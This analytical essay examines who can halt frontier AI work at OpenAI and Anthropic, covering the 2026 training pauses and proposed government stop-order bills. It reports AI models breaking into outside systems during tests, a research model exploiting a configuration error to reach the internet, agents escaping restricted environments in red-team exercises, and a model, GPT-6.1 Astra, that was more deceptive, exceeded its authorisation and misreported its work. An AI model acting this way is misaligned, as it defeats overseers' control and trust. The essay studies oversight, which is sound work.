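The table applies the four elements to the people and bodies that could order or force a halt at each company.

| Person or body | Legal authority | Timely information | Independence | Surviving the reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's chief executive | Yes, for releases and training | Good, if staff report problems | Weak | Strong |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Explicit for releases, uncertain for training | Depends largely on executives | Mixed, because most directors sit on both boards | No pushback against two delays, but little is known about them |
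| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes, for releases and training | Good, if staff report problems | Weak | Strong |
| Anthropic's board | General authority, by majority vote | Usually after executives have decided | Mixed, with four directors elected by the trust | Untested |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Only through the directors it elects | Usually after executives have decided | Strong | Founders and employees together could overrule it |

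At both companies, the people who could stop a model fastest are also among those who gain most from continuing. Several halts happened in 2026 despite this incentive.

### The halts of 2026

Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. On 31 August it said that it had halted cybersecurity evaluations by outsiders and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Other training continued. The pause came six months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, so a company evidently does not need a pledge to pause, but Anthropic itself chose how much to stop and for how long.

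OpenAI's pauses were broader. On 18 August, after the attack on Hugging Face, it announced that it had paused some frontier training and was moving resources towards safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It restarted its largest training run ten days later.

Besides the attack, another reason was that OpenAI had found its Astra model might reach the Critical level in cyberattacks, which requires safeguards even during development. Not For Private Gain accepts that the Preparedness Framework had some effect here. But OpenAI had never written down which safeguards a Critical model needed, so it had to work them out when it already had one.

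The next pause began on 20 September, when OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the internet.

After repairs, OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company did not announce the restart until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Outsiders therefore could not question the decision before it took effect.

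#### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI also dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what it was authorised to do and for telling users what it had done. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor, according to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*. The news came shortly before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where it usually presents new products.

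The safety test worked as intended. The company ran it before the launch and cancelled the launch when the model failed.

#### Who made the decisions

OpenAI did not name the people who ordered the pauses. Jain explained why the company had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, but such decisions formally belong to Altman or his designee. OpenAI has said the Safety and Security Committee would oversee its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but not whether the committee ordered, requested or approved any of these halts. Anthropic does not appear to have said whether its board or trustees took part in its own pause.

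The committees may well have been involved in private. A chief executive who expects the directors to order a halt has good reason to order it first, in which case the directors' power would have influenced the decision without leaving a public record. The evidence also fits the simpler explanation that executives made these decisions on their own.

#### Does commerce always win?

OpenAI gave up a planned product and stopped its most valuable research for 11 days while competing closely with Anthropic. This is evidence against the claim that AI companies always put commercial interests first.

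Part of the explanation may be that the commercial cost was smaller than it looks. OpenAI already had the original GPT-6 Astra to sell. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a bad product, and businesses might have stopped trusting it with their systems. Caution may therefore have been profitable too. The summer's pauses came after public embarrassment, when continuing as before could have brought lawsuits and new laws.

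Executives do halt expensive work, but the known cases mostly followed an incident or a failed test, and a warning alone had not been enough. Two employees had warned OpenAI about poor monitoring before the attack, and afterward the company was willing to stop much more than they had reportedly asked for. GPT-6.1 Astra is the most encouraging case because OpenAI acted before any customer had used the model.

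None of these halts shows what would happen if directors ordered one and the chief executive objected.

### Whether a government could order a halt

US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models on 12 June 2026. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and access returned the next day. Officials can therefore stop a model without an AI-specific law if an existing law applies. But export controls govern who may receive a technology, so they are a poor substitute for a procedure that decides whether a model is safe.

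California's AI safety law relies mainly on reporting duties and fines, and the White House accord is voluntary. California's attorney general could ask a court to enforce the agreement with OpenAI, for example if the company ignored an order from the Safety and Security Committee. The EU AI Act allows the European Commission to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

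#### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft bill on government stop orders. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

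Under Anthropic's draft bill, independent evaluators would examine the companies periodically. They would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing an assessment, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* explained that Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to shut the model down, and that no other federal agency could suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

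A government could use a stop order to punish a company it disliked, and the Trump administration had already banned Anthropic from Pentagon contracts in February. Requiring the government to go before a judge would help prevent such misuse, because it would have to produce evidence. The procedure need not be slow, since judges can act within days in an emergency.

The word "imminent" is a bigger obstacle. An evaluator might find that a model often escapes its restrictions but be unable to say when or how it would cause a billion dollars of damage. The Hugging Face attack was serious, but it killed nobody, and the earlier warning signs probably would not have persuaded a judge. Periodic assessments could also miss a model that a company releases between them. If the company publishes the model's weights, a later order cannot recall the copies.

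Anthropic says the bill would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called it "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading developers had done. But he thought it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte that would authorize the government to halt deployment of dangerous models.

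Anthropic has an obvious interest in how easily officials can stop its products, especially after June. It would be unfair to dismiss the draft on that basis alone, since the company also proposes mandatory tests and outside evaluation for itself. But Congress should compare the alternatives before letting the company that most recently faced a stop order set the conditions for the next one.

#### State laws and rival bills

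The draft would also override some state rules on disclosing risks, outside audits and reporting incidents. In June, Anthropic said that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate." Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* says the draft contradicts this statement, but the statement allowed for a strong federal law to replace state rules. The disagreement is over whether this bill is strong enough to justify giving those rules up. Democrats in Congress have largely resisted attempts to weaken protections in California, Illinois and New York.

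A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to put models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations through a Department of Energy testing programme before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Companies that released a model without complying would face daily fines.

Anthropic's draft bill puts the burden of proof on officials, who must persuade a judge that disaster is imminent to keep a model off the market, whereas the Hawley-Blumenthal bill puts it on the developer, who must complete the tests before selling a model. The Hawley-Blumenthal rule would catch more dangerous models but delay many safe ones, and the department would need enough specialists to avoid a long queue. Congress had passed neither bill when it left for the November elections, and President Trump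 had dismissed calls to slow AI development as "negative forces".
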